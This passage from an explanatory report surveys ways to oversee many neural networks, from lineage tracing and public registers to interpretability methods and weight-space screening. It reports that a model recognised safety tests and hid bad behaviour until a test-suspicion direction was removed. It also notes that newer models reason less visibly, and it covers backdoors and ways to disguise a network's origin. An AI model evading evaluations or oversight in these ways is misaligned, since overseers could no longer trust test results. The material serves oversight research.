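| A | 4, −4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3.00 |
| B | 4, −4, 1, −1, 0, 0 | 2.67 |
| C | 4, −4, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2.39 |
| D | 4, −4, −1, 1, 0, 0 | 2.67 |

The method starts by measuring the distance between each pair of networks. It subtracts each weight in one network from the matching weight in the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. If the networks have several layers, it does this for each layer and averages the results. A and B differ by 1 in two places, so they are √2, or 1.41, apart. The distance is also 1.41 for A and D and for B and C, 2.00 for A and C, 2.83 for B and D, and 3.16 for C and D. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a short distance suggests that two networks are related. In a real family of 21 networks, distance and the number of steps between two members had a correlation of 0.99.

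Distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot tell parent from child. For that the method uses kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (weight − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (weight − mean)²]²

A's kurtosis is 85.3 ÷ 5.33², or 3.00. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis falls almost steadily during fine-tuning, perhaps because a narrow task needs less variety in the weights. A has a higher kurtosis than B, so the arrow runs from A to B. Kurtosis rises during a base model's original training, so the user has to know which kind of training produced the networks.

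To assemble the tree, the method gives every possible arrow a score, equal to the distance plus a penalty if the arrow runs from lower to higher kurtosis. A standard algorithm then finds the set of arrows with the lowest total score that has no loops and gives every network except one a single parent. Here, those arrows are A to B, B to C and A to D, with a total score of 4.24. The penalty is modest, so a misleading kurtosis value does not necessarily make the tree wrong. If the collection contains several families, the method first separates them by distance.

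Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on more than 500 image networks whose parentage they knew because they had made the family trees themselves. In four groups of 105 networks, each group descended from five base models, the method correctly identified between 83% and 100% of the links from parent to child. In a deeper tree of 121 networks, it identified 79%. It misplaced only one of five public versions of Stable Diffusion.

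Ordinary uploads are messier. In 2025, Horwitz and colleagues ran the same method on three families from Hugging Face, and it found the right parent for only 19% to 51% of the networks. They raised this to between 79% and 85% by adding rules based on how people use the site:

- Parents almost always have earlier upload dates than their children (99.7% of documented pairs).
- Quantised networks almost never have children (99.4% have none).
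- Exact duplicates count as childless too, so that they do not compete with the original for its descendants.

Without the rule about quantised networks, accuracy on one family, based on Meta's Llama, fell from 80% to 37%. The team had reduced these families to a few hundred members and used the parents named by uploaders as the correct answers. The result may not hold for undocumented networks. For example, a file from a hospital's supplier may have no upload date.

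The amount of computing is manageable. The 2024 team needed 35 seconds on a graphics processor to compare 10,000 simulated networks with one another. The work grows with the square of the number of networks, so comparing a million would take about four days. Fetching the files is a bigger job, because a network with 7 billion weights occupies about 15 gigabytes. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes instead. In a very small test, which compared 15 real networks with eight candidate ancestors, it correctly identified the parent of all 13 networks that had one among the candidates and made no false matches.

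### How a network's origin can stay hidden

Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool to abstain when the evidence is weak, because they consider a false accusation worse than failing to detect that two models are related. They had in mind a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that a Huawei model derived from one of Alibaba's. One statistical pattern in the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis.

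Anyone who wants to hide a network's origin can shuffle its hidden units. Swapping h1 and h2 in the exclusive-or network, along with the weights attached to them, leaves the output unchanged for every input, but the distance from the original is √20, or about 4.47. The faulty version, with −1 in place of −2, is only 1 away. A check based on distance alone would therefore judge the faulty network closely related to the original and the shuffled one unrelated. Some measures are unaffected by shuffling. Bin Adil and Aamir include one in their tool, but they accept that determined attackers can defeat fingerprints.

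Distillation trains one network to imitate another's outputs. A fault could pass from the original network to the new one this way, and comparing their weights would show no connection between them.

Many companies don't release their weights and offer access only over the internet. Ogawa and colleagues have a method for services that report the probability their network assigns to a given text. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later generations tend to inherit the increase. If B assigns the loan examples a higher probability than A does, and C assigns a higher probability to both the loan examples and some medical ones, the likely order is A, B, C. On 25 trees of seven or nine networks, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time, when guessing would succeed at most 17% of the time. These tests used the actual training examples, and the method assumes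 that the investigator knows all the tasks and that no member of the family is missing. A regulator examining a commercial service would rarely meet all these conditions.

### Estimating a score from a network's relatives

Even an incomplete atlas can help researchers estimate other missing information about networks. The 2025 team tried this on 17,500 relatives of Mistral-7B, a base model from the French company Mistral. Only 300 of them had a known score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a network prefers true answers to popular misconceptions. The team estimated each missing score by averaging the scores of the nearest scored networks, measuring distance by the number of arrows between them in either direction. With five neighbours, the estimates were off by 3.1 points on average, against 8.5 for a simple baseline that ignored the family tree.

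This accuracy is useful for a method that runs no networks, but the team could check it only on networks that already had scores. Those networks may be unusual, since people are more likely to publish results they are proud of. A small language model extracted the scores from model cards, so they include any errors made by the uploaders or by that model.

The method would mislead most where a fault is rare and new. If only one network in a family of 2,000 has acquired a backdoor, averaging its neighbours' scores would wrongly suggest that it is clean. Counting arrows also treats a light adjustment and a drastic retraining as the same distance. An overseer could still use the estimates to choose what to test, since a network that scores far below its relatives deserves a closer look. These estimates differ from predictions made by examining a network's own weights.

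### Networks on no public list

Horwitz and colleagues believe that companies and research laboratories hold many more models than the public collections do. They give no count, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one. A bank's fraud detector, the networks inside cars and phones, and a chatbot fine-tuned at home need never appear on a public site. Removing a model from Hugging Face does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

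An overseer with legal powers can require organisations to declare what they run, which is roughly how official registers work. The US government publishes an annual inventory of its agencies' uses of AI, which had more than 1,700 entries for 2024. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but the duty to register them, like the right to explanation, will probably have little effect before December 2027.

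| | Hugging Face | US federal inventory | EU database |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one entry describes | A published model | An agency's use of AI | A high-risk system, with its purpose, a short account of its data and logic, and its instructions |
| Who has to register | Nobody | Most civilian federal agencies | Providers of systems for Annex III uses, and public bodies that use them |
| What it omits | Anything unpublished | Private companies, intelligence agencies and the Defense Department's individual uses | Private users, and most systems that are high-risk through product law |

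The EU database would generally omit the hospital group's forty diagnostic networks because they are medical devices. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. Both registers are better than Hugging Face at identifying who is responsible for a system, but neither is organised by weights, so one entry may cover several networks and a dozen entries may rely on the same network.

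The ten lenders' networks should eventually appear in the EU database, but the Act does not require their entries to name a base model, so an overseer could read all ten without learning that the networks are related. One remedy would be to add a hash, a short code computed from the file of weights, to each entry. Identical files have identical hashes, but even slight fine-tuning changes the hash completely. Each lender would therefore have to register the base model's hash as well as its own network's, and would first have to find out which base model its network came from.

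## Reading one network in depth, and why it resists

Once the ten lenders know which base model they share, someone can examine that model closely. How much they can learn depends on why networks are hard to read.

### Burrell's three forms of opacity

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three ways a system can be opaque. The company or government that runs it may keep it secret. People may lack the skill to follow it, even with the code in front of them. Or the system may work in a way that doesn't match human reasoning, because it optimises very many quantities at once. A court can deal with secrecy, as in CK's case, and a hired expert can make up for a lack of skill, but neither can remove the mismatch between the system and human reasoning.

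Burrell illustrates the mismatch with a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person explaining why a digit is an 8 would probably mention its two closed loops. When Burrell displayed the weights of the hidden units as pictures, the pictures did not correspond to loops, bars or any other part of a digit that a person would name.

Burrell's other example is a spam filter with no hidden units. It ignores the order of the words, gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. With invented numbers, "our" might add 0.5, "visit" 0.4 and "dollar" 0.3, while "meeting" subtracts 0.6. An email containing all four words scores 0.6, and the filter blocks anything above zero. Anyone can check that sum. But people recognise this sort of fraud by its story, in which a stranger has a fortune to move and needs the reader's bank details. The weights don't represent that story, so knowing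 that "our" contributed 0.5 doesn't help anyone predict whether the filter would catch the same trick in different words.

### Adding one property at a time

If a plain sum of word weights can be opaque, the cause can't be something that only neural networks have. Anders Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) proposes looking for the cause by taking a model that anyone can follow, such as a short decision tree, adding one property that neural networks have, and checking whether people can still follow it.

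Søgaard applies the test to two kinds of opacity. A model has inference-opacity if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to an output. It has training-opacity if they cannot say how the training data led to its parameters. For a lender, inference-opacity would mean that experts cannot say why the network refuses people who have missed two payments, and training-opacity would mean that they cannot say which past loans made it do so. The table gives Søgaard's verdicts, with simplified examples.

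| Property added | Example of the altered model | Inference-opacity? | Training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A spam filter with a million word weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | A tree that asks whether income exceeds €2,150 | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | A tax that starts only above a threshold | No | No |
| Parameters with no defined meaning | A rule that uses one unnamed score | No | No |
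| Incremental training | An estimate revised after every example | No | Yes |

Size can make a classifier's decision hard to understand. If a filter classifies a 100-word film review containing eight positive words and four negative ones, "these eight outweigh those four" is a fair explanation. At the same rate, a million-word text would have 80,000 positive words and 40,000 negative ones, and nobody could hold the explanation in mind. Size doesn't hide how training produced the filter's parameters, though, because each weight comes from a count that anyone can repeat.

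Incremental training obscures how the data shaped a network's weights. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example. If the examples are 1 and then 0, the weight goes to 0.5 and then 0.25. If the order is reversed, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. The average of the two examples is 0.5 in either order, but the trained weight depends on which came last. In a large network, the effect of each example depends on the billions before it. Even two networks that receive the same data in the same order will respond differently to the examples if their random starting weights differ.

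Søgaard's conclusion about size is convincing for the spam filter but less so for decision trees. A balanced tree with a million endpoints reaches any decision in twenty yes-or-no questions, so a person could explain one decision without knowing the rest of the tree. Most neural networks have no such short path, because a large share of the weights contributes to every answer. Size may therefore make networks opaque in combination with this mixing, and a test that adds one property at a time cannot detect combined effects.

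The online essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* also argues that inscrutability has little to do with deep learning itself, and that a more readable alternative is probably impossible. The argument seems right for tasks like conversation, where any capable system would have to contain a great deal of information. It does not apply to Rudin's three-line rule for predicting arrests, which is readable because the task requires little information.

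### Obstacles inside the network

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have hidden units by letting the features overlap, rather than giving each feature its own unit. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed tiny networks doing this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

Suppose a lender's network has only two activations in which to store three facts about an applicant. It can give each fact a direction, spaced evenly like the blades of a three-bladed fan:

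- missed a payment: (1, 0)
- self-employed: (−0.5, 0.87)
- moved recently: (−0.5, −0.87)

If several facts are true, the network adds their directions. To read a fact back, it multiplies each activation by the matching number in that fact's direction, adds the results, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative.

| True of the applicant | Activations | Missed a payment | Self-employed | Moved recently |
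|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-employed | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Moved recently | −0.5, −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missed a payment, self-employed | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Storage works perfectly when one fact is present at a time, weakly when two are, and not at all when three are. A network can therefore use superposition if the features seldom occur together. The first activation, inspected alone, responds to payments, employment and house moves, which seem unrelated. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A network with thousands of activations has room for far more directions that barely interfere, and the person inspecting it has no list of what they are.

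Hidden units can also come in any order. Shuffling them can disguise where a network came from, and it limits how useful one reader's notes are to another. A layer of n units has n! possible orders, and the network computes the same function in all of them if the weights move with the units. For the digit network with 512 hidden units, n! has 1,167 digits. Doubling the weights that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out also leaves the output unchanged, at least for units like those in the exclusive-or network. A note that unit 37 detects missed payments in one network may therefore be useless for another that behaves identically. It is more likely to apply to a fine-tuned descendant, since fine-tuning usually leaves the units in the same order.

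Another difficulty is that a behaviour can have more than one correct explanation. A circuit is a part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour. Suppose someone builds the exclusive-or network with four hidden units, where h3 and h4 duplicate h1 and h2:

output = 0.5·h1 − 1·h2 + 0.5·h3 − 1·h4

Any output above 0.4 counts as a yes. A researcher who switches off h3 and h4 finds that every answer is still right and concludes that h1 and h2 are the circuit. A colleague who switches off h1 and h2 instead concludes that the circuit is h3 and h4. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched very small networks exhaustively and found many circuits that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly, as well as several incompatible interpretations of a single circuit. In a large network, where an exhaustive search is impossible, a researcher may find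 one good circuit and not know how many others exist.

Some questions about networks are also provably hard for computers. A refused applicant might ask which items on a ten-item form were enough by themselves to guarantee the refusal. The obvious way to confirm that income and missed payments were enough is to hold those two fixed and try every combination of the other eight. If each item has ten possible values, that takes 100 million runs, or more than a day at a thousandth of a second per run. That pair is also only one of 1,024 possible sets of items to consider.

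In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet, Pérez and Subercaseaux proved that no method can answer this question quickly for every network with hidden layers, assuming P ≠ NP, a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists believe. Finding the smallest sufficient set of items is even harder. For a plain weighted sum, like the spam filter, both problems can be solved quickly. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved similar results about finding the smallest circuit for a behaviour, and showed that some versions of that problem are hard even to approximate.

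No theorem shows that people cannot understand neural networks. These proofs concern the worst case, showing that any fast method would fail on some networks, but trained networks may be easier than the ones constructed for the proofs. The proofs also address precisely stated questions, many of them about finding the smallest explanation or a guaranteed one, and an overseer often needs less.

### Dictionaries, circuits and lenses

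Researchers have usually responded to superposition by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites each set of the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. A person or an AI model then labels each entry after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In the lending example, a successful autoencoder would turn the activations (0.5, 0.87) into "missed a payment, self-employed".

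The dictionaries leave things out, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, mention unpredictable gaps in coverage. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much the gaps matter by considering what happens when a dictionary's version of the activations replaces the real ones. The language model then usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. Dictionaries have improved since then, but a fault could still lie in the part that a dictionary misses. Dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can also score respectably on some of the usual measures, so a good score is weak evidence that the labels describe anything the network learned.

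Researchers use circuit tracing to study how a network's parts work together. They estimate how much each feature or neuron contributed to an output, keep the ones that mattered, and then alter those to see whether the output changes as expected. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this with the network's own neurons, which avoids training a dictionary. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", small groups of neurons represented the step from the city to its state, and altering them changed the answer.

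The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, translates activations into single words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each possible output would change if each activation rose slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts and uses the average to read which words a given set of activations favours. Once the average for a layer has been computed, applying it takes only one multiplication, which needs little compute.

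Averaging can mislead. If the slopes linking an activation to the word "Texas" are 2, 2 and −7 at three positions, the average is −1, and the activation appears to count against "Texas" when it usually counts in favour. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, that sorts activations into clusters, averages each separately and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It better revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They present this as an early result, like one a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

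### Putting activations into sentences

A single word cannot express something like "the user is probably testing me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic therefore built natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary prose. The method uses two altered copies of the network under study:

1. The researchers record the network's activations at one layer, somewhere past the middle, while it processes a text.
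2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations and writes a description of a few paragraphs.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the rebuilt activations closer to the real ones.

The idea is that if the reconstructor can rebuild the activations from a description, the description must contain much of the information in them. The procedure does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The verbaliser initially produces nonsense, so the researchers begin by training both copies on text summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and penalise large departures from that starting point.

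They score the result by comparing it with the crude strategy of always guessing the average activations:

score = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction ÷ squared error of guessing the average)

Suppose the real activations are 3 and 1, the average is 1 and 1, and the reconstruction is 2 and 1.5. The reconstruction's squared error is 1² + 0.5², or 1.25. Guessing the average gives an error of 2² + 0², or 4. The score is 1 − 1.25/4, or about 0.69. Natural language autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries alone, so their descriptions still miss between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation in the activations.

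One test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the second, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was large enough, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, though the failed attempts leave much unexplained.

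The method also helped researchers find out why an early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Such a finding is close to ideal for an overseer, because it identifies something a developer can correct.

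The main weakness is that descriptions can include invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring positions are more likely to be true. A claim about a hidden aim can't be checked against the text the way a claim about a king can. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, objects that nobody can trace which part of the activations produced a given statement, so the verbaliser may invent the thoughts an overseer is looking for.

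Fraser-Taliente and colleagues answer this indirectly. Their descriptions mentioned that a model suspected a test more often during tests than in ordinary use, and less often after changes made the tests more realistic. This supports using many descriptions to measure how often something happens more than it supports trusting any single description.

All this takes a lot of storage and training for a large population. For a 15-gigabyte network, the verbaliser takes up another 15 gigabytes, and a reconstructor with two-thirds of the layers takes up about 10. For the 500 base models in the invented example, the extra files total 12.5 terabytes, which is manageable. For all million networks, they total 25,000 terabytes, and somebody has to train two million extra networks. An overseer might use a base model's verbaliser and reconstructor on its descendants, but would have to check each reuse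 because fine-tuning changes the activations.

Using the method also takes time. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own activations. If a description is 150 words long, or about 200 tokens, then describing every token requires at least 200 times as much computing as running the network on the text. A conversation of 1,000 tokens would produce 150,000 words of description, which would take about ten hours to read. Reading the descriptions of one such conversation for each of the 500 base models would take a person nearly three working years, and doing the same for each of the million networks would take about 5,500. Most backdoor triggers would not appear in a network's one conversation.

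AI agents can do much of this reading. In an automated test on a network that researchers had deliberately misaligned, agents with access to the descriptions found the root cause more often than agents without them.

### Are neurons already clean?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay arguing that most of this machinery is unnecessary. Cammarata maintains that the field misread its evidence for superposition and that researchers can study neurons directly. The argument carried weight partly because Cammarata had helped produce that evidence.

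The best-known polysemantic neuron came from InceptionV1, an early image network, and responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both. The essay explains many other odd combinations as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well think it detected two unrelated things.

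Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping the size and the data the same. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. In the new version, 99–100% did. For Qwen3-32B, a language model, the essay gives rough figures from preliminary audits. They count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately:

| What the neuron responds to | Share |
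|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related ones | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Both the networks and the tools have changed since then, so the increase can't be attributed to either alone. Cammarata acknowledges that the newer figures also depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations matter.

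In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more careful measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those sub-networks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

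That accuracy is less useful than it sounds for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and predictions based on its description are right for 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the predictions would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but would also flag 4,995 of the others. The neuron would fire in fewer than 2% of the flagged passages.

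It is also unclear how far one model's results extend to others. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

| Family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
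| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Larger models need more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of their total. For anyone reading the neurons, the number matters more than the share. At one minute per neuron, reading the 286,000 that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would take more than two and a half working years. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure, which concerns what the neurons respond to.

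*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model makes the model more likely to output the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A description based only on the texts that activate the neuron misses this. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that facts are usually spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

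Other researchers objected strongly to Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford dismissed it as barely more than a hunch that leaves the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work, and thought the essay gave outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

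Potts's charge was fairer in October than it is now, since the November experiments tested parts of the hunch and mostly supported them. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because Cammarata counts neurons with a recognisable job and Hilton is talking about the workings of the whole network. Small errors in describing neurons add up when someone tries to explain an output. Suppose 90% of the descriptions are right and a behaviour depends on a hundred neurons, as verb agreement did in the circuit that Arora and colleagues found. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all hundred descriptions are right is about 1 in 38,000. At 97%, it is about 1 in 21. An explanation can survive a few mistakes, but the reader won't know which descriptions are wrong.

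It is also unclear how much of this applies to the most capable commercial models, whose designs are secret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work and thinks at least some of it will transfer, but points out that outsiders cannot tell.

Readable neurons would be especially useful for comparing a fine-tuned network with its base model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning in networks that had backdoors or other planted behaviours. The comparison helped an auditor find what the fine-tuning had added. An overseer who had read a base model carefully could examine only the changes in each descendant, as long as somebody had recorded which base model it came from. Shone and Dunlap also found that most methods they tested for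 making a network "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it. An overseer should therefore be wary of a supplier's assurance that fine-tuning has fixed a fault.

### Two laboratories change their aims

Two of the laboratories best placed to pursue complete understanding were turning to other work while outsiders argued about whether it had come closer. Nanda had led much of this research at Google DeepMind. Introducing an interview with him, Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead, and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

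Nanda, Engels and six colleagues explain the change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Their team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now works on problems where it can measure progress. They had spent much of 2024 improving the technical scores of sparse autoencoders without learning whether the dictionaries were useful. Results on practical tasks were often disappointing. For example, they had expected classifiers based on dictionary entries to cope better with unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. The dictionaries were more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

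The new approach follows an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour was 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to suspecting a test, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They did not need to understand the rest of the network.

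Anthropic announced its own change on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main goal had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritizes work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching a model's unstated bad intentions and finding out why incidents happened. One reason is that reading what models write is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's.

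Neither announcement shows that complete understanding is impossible. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot rule it out, and both laboratories have products to release and incidents to explain, which favours research that produces useful results soon. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for carrying on because researchers are still finding simpler and more accurate circuits, and because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if every method has to outperform methods that need fewer resources and never look inside the network, researchers will keep the ones that do, whether or not they increase anyone's understanding.

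The narrower aims suit an overseer who is looking for a particular fault. A direction that corresponds to suspecting a test can show that a clean result is false, even if the rest of the network is not understood. It helps less with faults that nobody has thought of. To find those, the overseer would want something closer to the full account that both laboratories have stopped treating as their main goal.

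## Screening the weights of many networks at once

An overseer can train a neural network to sort a million others instead of reading them one by one. The sorter takes each network's weights as input, much as an image classifier takes pixels, and estimates some property of that network. Researchers call this weight-space learning. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says the field grew quickly once large collections of trained networks became available and researchers began to treat the networks as data.

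### Weights as data

To train a screening network, researchers first collect networks for which the property of interest is already known, such as their accuracy, the data they learned from, or whether they have a backdoor. Each network's weights are an input, and the known property is the label. The researchers train the screening network until its estimates match the labels, then test it on networks they held back. Many screening methods don't run the networks they assess, so an overseer could screen a hospital's diagnostic networks without access to any scans.

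Crude summaries of a network's weights can be enough to predict its accuracy. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues trained 120,000 small image networks on four datasets and reduced each layer to a few statistics, such as the mean, the variance and the extremes. For the hidden layer of the exclusive-or network, whose six weights are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and −1, the mean is 0.5 and the extremes are −1 and 1. Their predictor used only such summaries and accounted for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy. In the same year, Gabriel Eilertsen and colleagues showed in *Classifying the Classifier* that weights also contain some information about the training data and procedure.

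There is reason to be cautious about predicting a network's accuracy from its weights. Researchers who build collections of networks for this work deliberately vary training settings, such as the step size, and a setting can affect both the weights and the accuracy. A predictor may therefore be detecting the settings, in which case its estimates could be wrong for a network trained with different ones.

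### The order of the hidden units

Any method that sorts networks by their weights has to handle reordered hidden units. The table shows the exclusive-or network, the same network with its hidden units swapped, and a miswired version in which only the two output weights are swapped. The miswired version outputs −2 instead of 1 on the input 0, 1.

| | Hidden-layer weights | Output weights | Sorted weights | Unit-by-unit sum |
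|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1 | 1, −2, 0 | −1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and −2, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Units swapped | 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 0 | −2, 1, 0 | the same | 2 |
| Miswired | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1 | −2, 1, 0 | the same | −1 |

A method that reads the weights in order wrongly treats the original and the swapped network as different. Sorting each layer's weights by size removes that difference, but it also makes the miswired network look like the other two. Using means or extremes has the same weakness. The last column avoids both problems by multiplying each hidden unit's added constant by its outgoing weight and summing the results. For the original, that is 0 × 1 + (−1) × (−2), or 2. Reordering the units leaves this sum unchanged, but miswiring them can change it because each product combines values from the same unit.

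Researchers can build this symmetry into the sorting network by restricting it to calculations of that kind. One way is to treat each network as a graph, with a point for every unit and a line for every weight, and have each point repeatedly collect information along its lines. This takes a lot of computing when there are millions of lines. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) reduces the work by making one pass over the individual weights and then merging each layer into a few points. For a network of 21 million weights, this shrinks the graph from 46,951 points and 19.8 million lines to 88 points and 123 lines, so further passes take almost no computing.

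The alternative is to choose a task in which the order of the units doesn't matter. An overseer can run the networks on chosen inputs and compare their outputs, which are the same however the units are ordered. Or the overseer can compare only networks fine-tuned from the same parent, whose units are usually still in the same order.

### From laboratory collections to Hugging Face

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested their method on 1,600 ResNet-18 image classifiers, with 11 million weights each, and on vision transformers, which apply the basic design of language models to images. The table converts their rank correlations into the share of pairs of networks that each method ranked correctly by accuracy. Random guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly.

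| Networks | Simple statistics | Graph of individual weights | Best hierarchical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| ResNet-18, with a tenth of the training examples | 84% | 87% | 93% |
| Vision transformers, 21 million weights | 94% | 90% | 97% |
| Vision transformers of unfamiliar shapes | 90% | 79% | 93% |

The hierarchical method helps most when labelled examples are scarce, as they usually are outside a laboratory. The networks in the last row had combinations of width and depth that were absent from training. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers made both these networks and the training networks by cutting down the same eight public networks.

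Networks in public use vary much more. Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, trained a system on 2,000 vision networks from Hugging Face, which together contain 171 billion weights. Nearly a third had names that did not indicate their design, and about half came with no information about their training data. The system cuts each network's weights into pieces of equal length, then learns to compress and reconstruct the pieces, so it needs no labels. A small predictor can then learn from the compressed versions.

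Falk and colleagues report that their system often outperformed ones trained on purpose-made collections. But they mainly tested it by generating weights for new networks, which is weak evidence that it could find a fault in an existing one. Their system is based on SANE, which does not build in the symmetry and has to learn it from shuffled copies. When Kalogeropoulos and colleagues used SANE to predict accuracy on ResNet-18 networks, it ordered 82% of pairs correctly, against 95% for their own method. They attribute SANE's lower score mainly to a training set about a fifth the size of the one its designers had used.

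### Backdoored twins

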